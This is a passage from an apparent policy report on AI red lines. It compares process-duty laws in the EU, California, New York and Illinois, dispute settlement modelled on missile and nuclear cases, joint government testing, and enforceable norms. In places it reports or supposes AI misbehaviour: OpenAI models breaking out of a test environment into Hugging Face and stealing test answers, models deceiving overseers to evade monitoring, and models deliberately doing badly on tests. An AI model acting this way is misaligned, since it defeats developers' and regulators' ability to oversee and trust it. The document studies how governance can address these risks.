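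Karnofsky also warns that if-then commitments do not suit harms that build up through many small incidents, which could include an AI gradually gaining influence over a company's decisions. They work even less well for deception, since a model that is good at misleading testers may never set off the trigger. Protections against deception would have to apply to every model above a certain size, whatever its test results.

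## Requiring procedures in place of a ban

Some legislatures have written rules that apply to every AI model above a certain size, whatever its test results. California and New York each passed a bill that barred companies from releasing a model if the risk was too great, but neither ban became binding law. The laws that replaced them rely mainly on process duties, as do the laws of the European Union and Illinois. Process duties are duties to follow a procedure, such as assessing and reporting risk, rather than to avoid an outcome.

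### From "systemic risk" to a company's own criteria

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of uses but no capability of a general-purpose model. Instead, it places extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market or on matters such as public health and safety, and can spread at scale. Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve.

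Two competent inspectors could easily disagree about whether a model fits that definition, so the Act lets officials initially replace that judgment with a calculation. It presumes that a model fits once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception.

Article 55 sets out what the developer must do next, and applying it also requires judgment. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The article does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

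The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail but leaves that decision to the developer. A company that signs the safety chapter must write down its own risk acceptance criteria, including tiers of risk defined by measurable capabilities. It then compares each model with those criteria and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. This resembles an if-then commitment in which the company sets the condition. The Commission's AI Office receives the company's framework and a report on each model, and can challenge them, but the code sets no common limit for the office to apply.

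The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Schwab and colleagues explain that signatories can use the code to show compliance, but only a harmonized European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard existed for general-purpose models as of July 30, 2026, when the researchers finished collecting data. A later EU law, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

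The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026, a year after their duties under the Act began. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Schwab and colleagues studied eleven jurisdictions with an AI evaluation body, and of these only the EU has given its body the power to act on its findings. The AI Office has also hired outside help, including METR to assess loss of control.

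As of December 2026, these powers are four months old. They could matter more than the code, because an official who finds a company's criteria too lax can demand changes. But the demand would rest on the official's judgment about acceptable risk, which the company could contest in court. Schwab and colleagues also cite the researcher Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile.

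### What California gave up after the veto

California's first attempt, *SB 1047*, came much closer to setting a red line. The bill, which the Legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

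Much of the dispute was about how sure a developer would have to be. Critics said companies would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill at that time required only "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care". Courts routinely apply that standard to drivers and doctors, but they can compare a doctor with many others who have treated the same illness. Courts would have much less settled practice to use for comparison when a company releases a model more capable than any before it.

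Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, and legislators wrote SB 53 to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

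SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

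SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers much of the same ground as the Beijing list, but the law uses it to require procedures instead of to impose a ban. A large developer breaks the law by failing to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, departing from that framework, or making misleading statements about it. Releasing a model that poses such a risk is not by itself a violation. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the company sets those thresholds.

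The definition leaves out information that is already available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This settles one question in measuring uplift, because a developer cannot excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. Someone still has to judge whether information scattered across scientific papers is substantially similar to a model's clear instructions.

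### What New York passed and what it kept

New York's legislature also passed a ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have applied before public release. Developers would also have had to put appropriate safeguards in place. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such obligations "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

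Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". City & State New York (2025) reported that she had opened negotiations by proposing a text nearly identical to SB 53, which California had changed significantly at the urging of AI developers.

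The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It no longer prohibits deployment that creates an unreasonable risk, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. It still requires a published framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours. It newly requires sending the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

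| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act, final text | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion | At least 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
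| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's objection had some merit, since a developer can learn little from the phrase "unreasonable risk" about what it may do. But the rewrite also replaced the first version's specific requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the final text requires only published summaries. An inspector could have used the detailed records to check a company's results.

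The rewrite also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. The first version included any critical failure of technical controls that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This would probably have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Under the final text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face incident caused neither.

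A different clause, found in both SB 53 and the Illinois law, might still have applied. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their "controls or monitoring", if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the closest American law comes to the Beijing line on deceiving overseers, though it requires a report and does not forbid the model. The clause exempts behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could disagree about whether the exemption applied. They could also disagree about whether stealing the answers to a test deceives the company that set it.

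The final New York text does contain one flat ban. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a facial prohibition, because an official only has to look for the statement in the state's records. However, the statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The filing duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a full year of penalties would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.1% of its revenue.

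### Auditors in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of this and adds an outside check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own reports to independent verification. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's bill originally contained a similar requirement, but legislators dropped it before the bill passed.

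Starting January 1, 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, but the company may forbid the auditor from copying material or taking it off the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

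The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Since the law requires a company to follow its own framework, a good auditor could catch one that promised ten safety tests and ran six. But the auditor does not have to decide whether ten tests were enough, or whether the company should have released the model after seeing the results.

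### What the authorities can check

The four laws create many facts for an official to check, but none of those facts establishes that a model is safe enough.

| Law | What an authority can check as fact | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Training compute; whether the developer notified the Commission in time; whether it tested the model; whether a signatory wrote down its criteria and submitted its reports | Whether the tests were good enough; whether the developer reported an incident "without undue delay"; whether the risk was acceptable |
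| California SB 53 | Whether the framework is on the company's website; whether a report accompanied the model; how many days passed between a recorded discovery and the incident report | Whether the company's thresholds are low enough; whether a statement was misleading; whether the risk was acceptable |
| New York RAISE Act | The same documents; the disclosure statement; whether summaries of internal risk arrived on schedule | When the company had grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred; whether its protections were adequate; whether the risk was acceptable |
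| Illinois SB 315 | The same documents; whether an audit took place; whether the auditor was financially independent; when the company published the results | Whether compliance was "substantial"; whether the framework asks enough of the company; whether the risk was acceptable |

Some reporting deadlines are much easier for an official to enforce than others. Schwab and colleagues argue that without a stated period, there is no point at which a company breaches a reporting duty. By that test, New York's 72-hour deadline is better than Article 55's "without undue delay", though the EU's code sets deadlines for signatories. Even in New York, a company could dispute when the 72 hours began.

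### A sensible response or companies marking their own work

The best argument for process duties is that legislators do not yet know where to set the limit. Testers disagree about which results indicate real danger, and a number written into a statute may be badly wrong within a year. Under a process duty, companies can keep updating their methods while the government learns from the reports. New York's legislature found that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that the information was not always consistent or sufficient. Starting in 2028, the state's new AI office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

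These laws also give legal force to promises that companies could previously break without penalty. A large developer that ignores its own framework can already be fined in California, and the same will apply in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from January 2028. A state can enforce most of the duties with a small staff, because finding a missing document takes far less expertise than testing a frontier model.

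The case against requiring procedures is that a company largely decides what it has to comply with, and it can change its mind later. In New York and Illinois, a developer that materially weakens its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need approval. Under either state's law, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause training. Precise promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones, so the fines may encourage companies to be vague.

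Detection is weak as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a serious problem when the violation is a company's failure to run a test it promised. The Illinois audits should help, since the auditor can ask for the results, but they won't reveal much about a danger the company never promised to look for.

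Process duties are weakest against the red line on deception. All three states prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company whose model had misled its staff could honestly report that the model was under control. The company would have followed every procedure even though the model had crossed the red line.

These laws are a reasonable way to gather evidence, and a treaty could usefully include similar duties. But they are a poor substitute for a red line because a company can comply with all of them and still release a model that does what the line forbids. A drafter could make them stricter by combining New York's filing ban with the test records from its first bill and the auditors from Illinois. Such a rule might read: "No developer may run a model trained with more than the agreed amount of compute, except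 for testing, until it has filed its risk limits, its full test records and a report from an independent auditor who has repeated the tests."

An inspector could verify how much compute the developer used, when it filed each document, and whether the auditor had repeated the tests. Deciding whether the developer had chosen the right tests and set its risk limits low enough would still take judgment. But other governments could see those limits before anyone used the model and compare them with rival companies' limits.

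### Bans in twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for better wording in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Brazil. Their August 2026 study found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, counting guidance and unpassed bills as well as binding law.

| What the prohibition addresses | Number |
|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 |
| A capability of a system | 24 |
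| A harmful outcome | 13 |

None of the 127 takes effect at a set capability threshold. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 prohibitions on capabilities, and only about a fifth of the 24 are in binding law. One prohibition in the entire collection concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. The study left out military and national security rules, which may contain others.

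Countries that worry about the same danger write very different rules. On loss of control, Emirati ethics principles say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down in real time. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code tells a company not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. An inspector could check for a shutdown switch or a record of human approval much more easily than for compliance with the Emirati principle.

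Enforcement is also weak. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. Most of the others leave monitoring to the regulated company or don't name a monitor, and only about eight of the 127 name someone else. Absolute bans lack a stated means of detection more often than conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 having none. Many of them are in ethics charters or in criminal statutes, where the authorities wait for a complaint. Conditional bans are more often part of a regulatory system that already has inspectors. A red line is meant to be absolute, so its drafters could not assume that a monitor exists and would have to name one.

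Companies also do most of the testing themselves. The study found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Only six of the 136 are in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea have a binding duty that applies to the company that built the model.

These figures describe what the texts require, not what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some nonbinding rules may have more effect than their legal status suggests. The counts also depend on how each government divides its rules into sections, and a long guideline can produce many entries.

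The study excludes the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement a treaty on frontier AI would most need. Adding California, New York and Illinois would not supply the missing capability threshold, because all three states let each developer set its own.

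## Settling disputes between states over test results

Suppose a treaty set one threshold for every developer, such as taking over an agreed test network. American testers announce that a Chinese model has crossed it, and Beijing replies that the model failed when Chinese testers ran the test. Both teams could be honest, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average will fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

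Someone then has to decide which result counts. Applied to an AI test, the main options would work roughly as follows.

| Who decides | Who picks the test | Who gets access to the model | Standard of proof | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Each state | Its own testers, if they can obtain the model | Whatever convinces that government | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
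| A joint commission | Both sides, by agreement | Experts from both sides, if both consent | Both sides must agree | US–Soviet missile treaty |
| A technical secretariat | International staff, under rules set earlier | Its inspectors | Fixed in advance, such as "reasonable grounds" | Chemical weapons investigators in Syria |
| A political board | International staff | Inspectors, while board members see a report | Enough votes | International Atomic Energy Agency |
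| A standing expert panel | The panel, from an agreed list | The panel and its technicians | Expert agreement | UN missile experts in 2003, though they met only for that case |
| A court | Each side presents its own tests | Experts the court appoints, if the state lets them in | Whatever convinces most of the judges | International Court of Justice |

### Iraq's Al-Samoud 2

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from having missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. Iraq later declared two new missiles to UN inspectors, the Al-Samoud 2, which had flown as far as 183 kilometers in tests, and the Al-Fatah, which had flown as far as 161. Iraqi officials argued that the test missiles exceeded the limit because they lacked guidance equipment, which would make the finished ones heavier.

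In February 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, convened outside experts nominated by China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States (Blix, 2003, *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*). Russia's nominee could not attend. Experts from four countries each ran a computer simulation using Iraq's own data. After two days the panel agreed unanimously that both declared versions of the Al-Samoud 2 could exceed the limit, and Blix ordered Iraq to start destroying them by March 1.

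The panel did not rule on the Al-Fatah missile, even though it too had flown more than 150 kilometers. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said the experts first needed Iraq to clarify its data. According to UNMOVIC (2003), the UN inspection commission, Iraq gave the missile's range as 144 kilometers, and the inspectors ran out of time to get the missing information.

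Inspectors had also given Iraq a simpler rule. In 1994 they told it not to make the Al-Samoud's predecessor wider than 600 millimeters, and the Al-Samoud 2 measured 760. A tape measure would have been enough to check that limit, but width was only a proxy for range, and Blix based the destruction order on range.

Iraq and Russia disputed even the unanimous finding. A Russian deputy foreign minister called it "a technical matter" that needed more study, according to Islamweb's *UN Experts Say Iraqi Missile System Violates Rules*. Iraq still destroyed about 70 of the missiles before the inspectors left, and the United States and its allies invaded on March 20. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to cooperate with a panel.

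### Russia's 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. This limit was as precise as Iraq's, but no outsider had the authority to apply it. The two countries' right to inspect each other's sites expired in 2001. After that, the treaty's only forum for disputes was the Special Verification Commission, where the two governments had to agree.

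From 2013 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, later identified as the 9M729. The INF Treaty allowed test flights of more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one, so each flight looked legal by itself. Coats also said Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the Americans had detected the tests. An accuser in that position has to choose between releasing the evidence that would prove its case and protecting its intelligence sources.

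Russia denied that the 9M729 missile existed until the United States published its name, and then denied that its range exceeded the INF Treaty's limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* reports Russia's claim that the range is 480 kilometers, 10 less than an older missile's, because the warhead is heavier. Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty. OK, show it* proposed that the treaty's commission arrange for American technical experts to examine a 9M729. Instead, in January 2019, Russia showed foreign observers a launcher and a missile container, but the United States and most of its allies refused to attend. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, write that it is unclear whether either held the disputed missile. The commission had last met in December 2017, and the United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019.

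Better evidence came six years later, during the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source as saying that a 9M729 flew more than 1,200 kilometers on October 5, 2025. Reporters also saw pictures of fragments marked "9M729" from a Ukrainian village more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. If Russia fired that missile from its own soil, the missile exceeded the treaty's old range limit.

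In both cases, governments argued about which version of a missile counted, whether the object on display was the one that had flown, and who had the right to decide. No one disputed the number in the rule. The Al-Samoud 2 case moved quickly because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to open its sites and hand over its data, while Russia was under no such order.

### Boards, data centers and courts

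At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors check nuclear material and report to the director general, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its agreement. Under the standard agreement, the board can report a state to the Security Council without proof of a bomb if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. An AI treaty could copy this rule so that a state that blocks a test cannot benefit from the missing result.

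But politics affects what the board does with a report. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. When South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium without declaring it, the board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance.

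The organization set up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs stations around the world that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. It sends the results to member states, which decide for themselves what happened. The treaty has not entered into force. Once it does, a state could request an on-site inspection, but 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

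In Syria, OPCW staff can also name those responsible for chemical attacks. Member states gave them this power in 2018 by a vote of 82 to 24. The investigators name a perpetrator when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it carried out an attack. Russia, Syria's ally at the time, rejected their findings.

A court is the slowest option, and it can rule only if the accused state has accepted its authority. In May 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over whale hunting that Japan called scientific research. In March 2014 the judges ruled, by 12 to 4, that the program's design was not reasonable for its stated aims. An AI treaty would often need this kind of judgment, but by the end of a case that long, the disputed model would have been obsolete for years.

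### How far friendly testers disagree

Government AI institutes have practiced testing the same model together. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. They met weekly and shared their code. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these results:

| Team | School mathematics, percent correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
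|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

By reading each other's logs, the teams found that the gap in mathematics came from a limit on answer length and from the way software extracted the final answer from the text. The gap in reading arose because the Americans had spent extra time improving their instructions to the model. If a treaty had set the threshold at 80, the American team would have found a violation and the other two would not have, even though nobody had made a mistake.

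A later exercise involved nine members of the network and tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human graders with two AI models that graded the same transcripts for fraud and leaks of private information. In 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the language and the grading model, the human and AI graders disagreed on whether the agent had passed. Some tasks were ambiguous. Graders had to decide, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

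The hacking tests in that exercise were more encouraging. Teams varied the instructions, the tools and the randomness of the models' answers, and most changes had no significant effect on success. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, with one model solving about 68 percent of the tasks in one set and 11 percent in another. In a dispute, a state would therefore probably have more influence over the result by choosing the benchmark than by running the test.

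Even when the test stayed the same, about half the tasks in the easier set produced both successes and failures over ten attempts. The test environment was also faulty. In about half the runs covered by an automated scan, the agent needed a file that was missing or unusable. If a state offered its agent's failure on the test as reassurance, a rival could reasonably ask whether the test had worked.

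In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, agreed on common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). China does not belong to the network, which according to AISI has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already publishes tests of a rival's models. In 2025, under a White House plan that directs it to assess "adversary AI systems", it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

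In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about 8 months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about 2 months (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. But two of its nine benchmarks were not public. On one of those, which CAISI wrote itself, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. DeepSeek cannot check results from a private test, but publishing the test would let developers train for it.

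A ban on crossing a capability threshold would reverse everyone's incentives. DeepSeek now gains customers by claiming to be close to the frontier, and American officials may like to hear that it is not. Under a ban, a developer would want its model to score low, and a rival government would want it to score high.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much a dispute could depend on the wording of the rule. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it would have broken a rule that counts a single success. Moonshot could also have called the evidence incomplete, because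 the way the testers had to host the model meant they ran only some of their usual tests.

China's public reply that month addressed a different accusation, by American officials, that Chinese developers had copied American models by training on their answers. A Chinese ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that harmed Chinese interests, Baptista reported for Reuters. China was also building its own institutions. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) describes a state-led test for problems such as data leaks and false answers. The same month, President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Observers see it as a rival to American-led efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Two sets of official testers, each with its own benchmarks,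 would make a dispute harder to settle.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a missile

American and Chinese officials already have unequal access to each other's models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights, so American officials can run the models on their own computers without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the British and American testers ran the American models with some safeguards off, which takes the developer's cooperation. Chinese officials have no such arrangement. A treaty that gave both sides equal access would therefore require much more of the United States, and American companies would fear that inspectors might steal the weights.

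Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Missile export rules measure a rocket's range with full fuel tanks. Likewise, under a ban on a capability, one success should outweigh any number of failures, provided outsiders can replay the logs and confirm that nobody gave the model the solution.

The Al-Samoud 2 missile did not change between February and March, but a developer can retrain an AI model, or change the filters around it, between an accusation and a second test. Unless someone keeps an exact copy of the version that prompted the accusation, the two sides may test different models and report conflicting results that are both accurate.

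The best-qualified testers also work for the rival states. CAISI (2026) said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, which is normal for a government agency but disqualifies it as a judge. Rivals can sometimes agree to test each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. But anyone could already use those models, and both companies answer to the same government.

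### Acting on an ambiguous finding

A treaty body will often have to act before it is sure. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues set out five responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe.

The mildest response to a disputed test result is to ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. If that fails, inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious data center or team, for instance by checking a larger sample of its work. This is expensive for both sides, which gives the accused state a reason to keep good records. Next, inspectors can ask for more intrusive access. A compliance test might normally reveal only "yes" or "no", to protect secrets, but the two sides could agree to let it reveal more, or even to let people read the developer's code.

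In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centers while they investigate. The shutdown would stop any violation on the declared machines, but at a high economic cost.

The last response is a partial penalty, scaled to the likelihood of guilt. Suppose a state commits ten small violations, and the evidence for each makes guilt only 20 percent likely. A treaty that punishes only proven violations would impose no penalty, while one that imposes a fifth of the full penalty in each case would impose two full penalties in total. But an innocent state with ten equally suspicious records would receive the same punishment, so partial penalties suit repeated anomalies better than a single disputed test.

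### A specimen procedure

The following illustration combines a joint commission, an expert panel and a political board:

1. The accusing state gives the treaty's secretariat the logs of its test and the digital fingerprint of the model.
2. Within 48 hours the developer deposits a sealed copy of that model. It may not release the model or widen its use for 45 days.
3. The two governments have seven days to settle the matter in a joint commission.
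4. If they fail, the secretariat draws seven experts by lot from a standing list, leaving out citizens of both countries.
5. The experts oversee 30 runs of the agreed test inside the accused state, on computers that both sides have inspected. The accusing state chooses the tools and instructions for half the runs.
6. One valid success counts as crossing the line, and so does a refusal to hand over the model.
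7. A board of member states decides the penalty. It can overturn the experts' finding only by a three-quarters vote in which neither party takes part.

An inspector could record as fact when the developer deposited the model, whether its fingerprint matched, and how many runs ended in a takeover. Experts would have to judge whether the accuser's instructions gave away the solution, whether the model cheated, and whether it was deliberately doing badly. Even thirty runs would probably miss a model that succeeds one time in fifty. A state could also file complaints just to delay a competitor, so the treaty might allow each state only two complaints a year.

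The second step is the weakest because the accused side supplies the evidence. Anyone can check that the deposited copy of an open-weight model is the right one, but the developer of a secret model could hand over a weaker version, much as Russia may have displayed a container without the disputed missile. Requiring developers to register fingerprints during training would help, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that the weights match the declared run. Neither measure would expose a model that the developer never declared. If the accusing state knew of such a model only from its spies, it would have no fingerprint to submit and would have to either reveal how it knew or let its rival deny the accusation.

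## Keeping a red line that cannot be verified

A procedure for settling disputes is useless if outsiders never detect a possible violation. They could easily miss every violation of the Beijing lines on power-seeking and deceiving overseers, because a model can satisfy every proxy an inspector checks and still break them. Governments could still adopt these lines as norms, which are standards they expect each other to keep without inspection.

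### Schelling's focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can follow a common rule that nobody enforces. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate first. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better a meeting time than 12:40, but each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

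Schelling thought that enemies limit wars in much the same way. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but to settle on "some gas" they would have to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances. The Beijing line on copying comes close to a "no gas" rule, since a model either has a person's approval to copy itself or does not. The line on "unduly" increasing power is a "some gas" rule, and each government would set its own limit.

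A focal point helps only if each side would rather keep the rule as long as the other does. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI, and each values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. A public promise could make holding back the better choice by raising each government's estimate of *p* from, say, a half to three quarters. But if going ahead while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, going ahead would always be better, however much the governments trusted each other.

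Which of these situations applies depends on the red line. A government gains nothing from a model that deceives its own officials, so it has reason to keep the line on deception whatever its rivals do. But it gains a weapon if it secretly keeps a model that can break into foreign networks, so it has reason to cheat on the line on cyberattacks. The line on deception is therefore a better candidate for a norm. Companies may still neglect it, because looking for deception costs money and can delay a release.

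### What insiders can do with a norm

Some things an inspector cannot establish are obvious to the people involved. An inspector cannot tell from an invoice for extra servers whether an AI agent was seeking power, but the engineer who gave the agent its task may know that nobody asked for the servers. A norm gives that engineer a reason to object and a standard to cite when reporting the problem.

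AI workers have already defended limits that no treaty imposes. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop those restrictions in early 2026. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. Those limits concerned what a customer could do with a model, which anyone can read in a contract. Employees would find it harder to oppose a model's deception, because the model may deceive them too.

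Biology has an example of a norm that worked after someone broke it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. No global treaty specifically banned this, but scientists around the world condemned it within days. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made this a specific crime. The norm had not prevented the experiment, and the world learned of it only because journalists and then He Jiankui himself made it public.

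International promises that no one verifies can also lead to domestic laws that police and courts enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, requires its members to ban such weapons at home. In 1974 Britain made developing them a crime punishable by life imprisonment, and the United States passed a similar law in 1990. An AI treaty could likewise require each state to punish people who knowingly conceal a model's deception, even if foreign inspectors could not detect the concealment.

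### The nuclear taboo

The best-studied norm of this kind is the one against using nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. The norm was not yet secure in 1955, when President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

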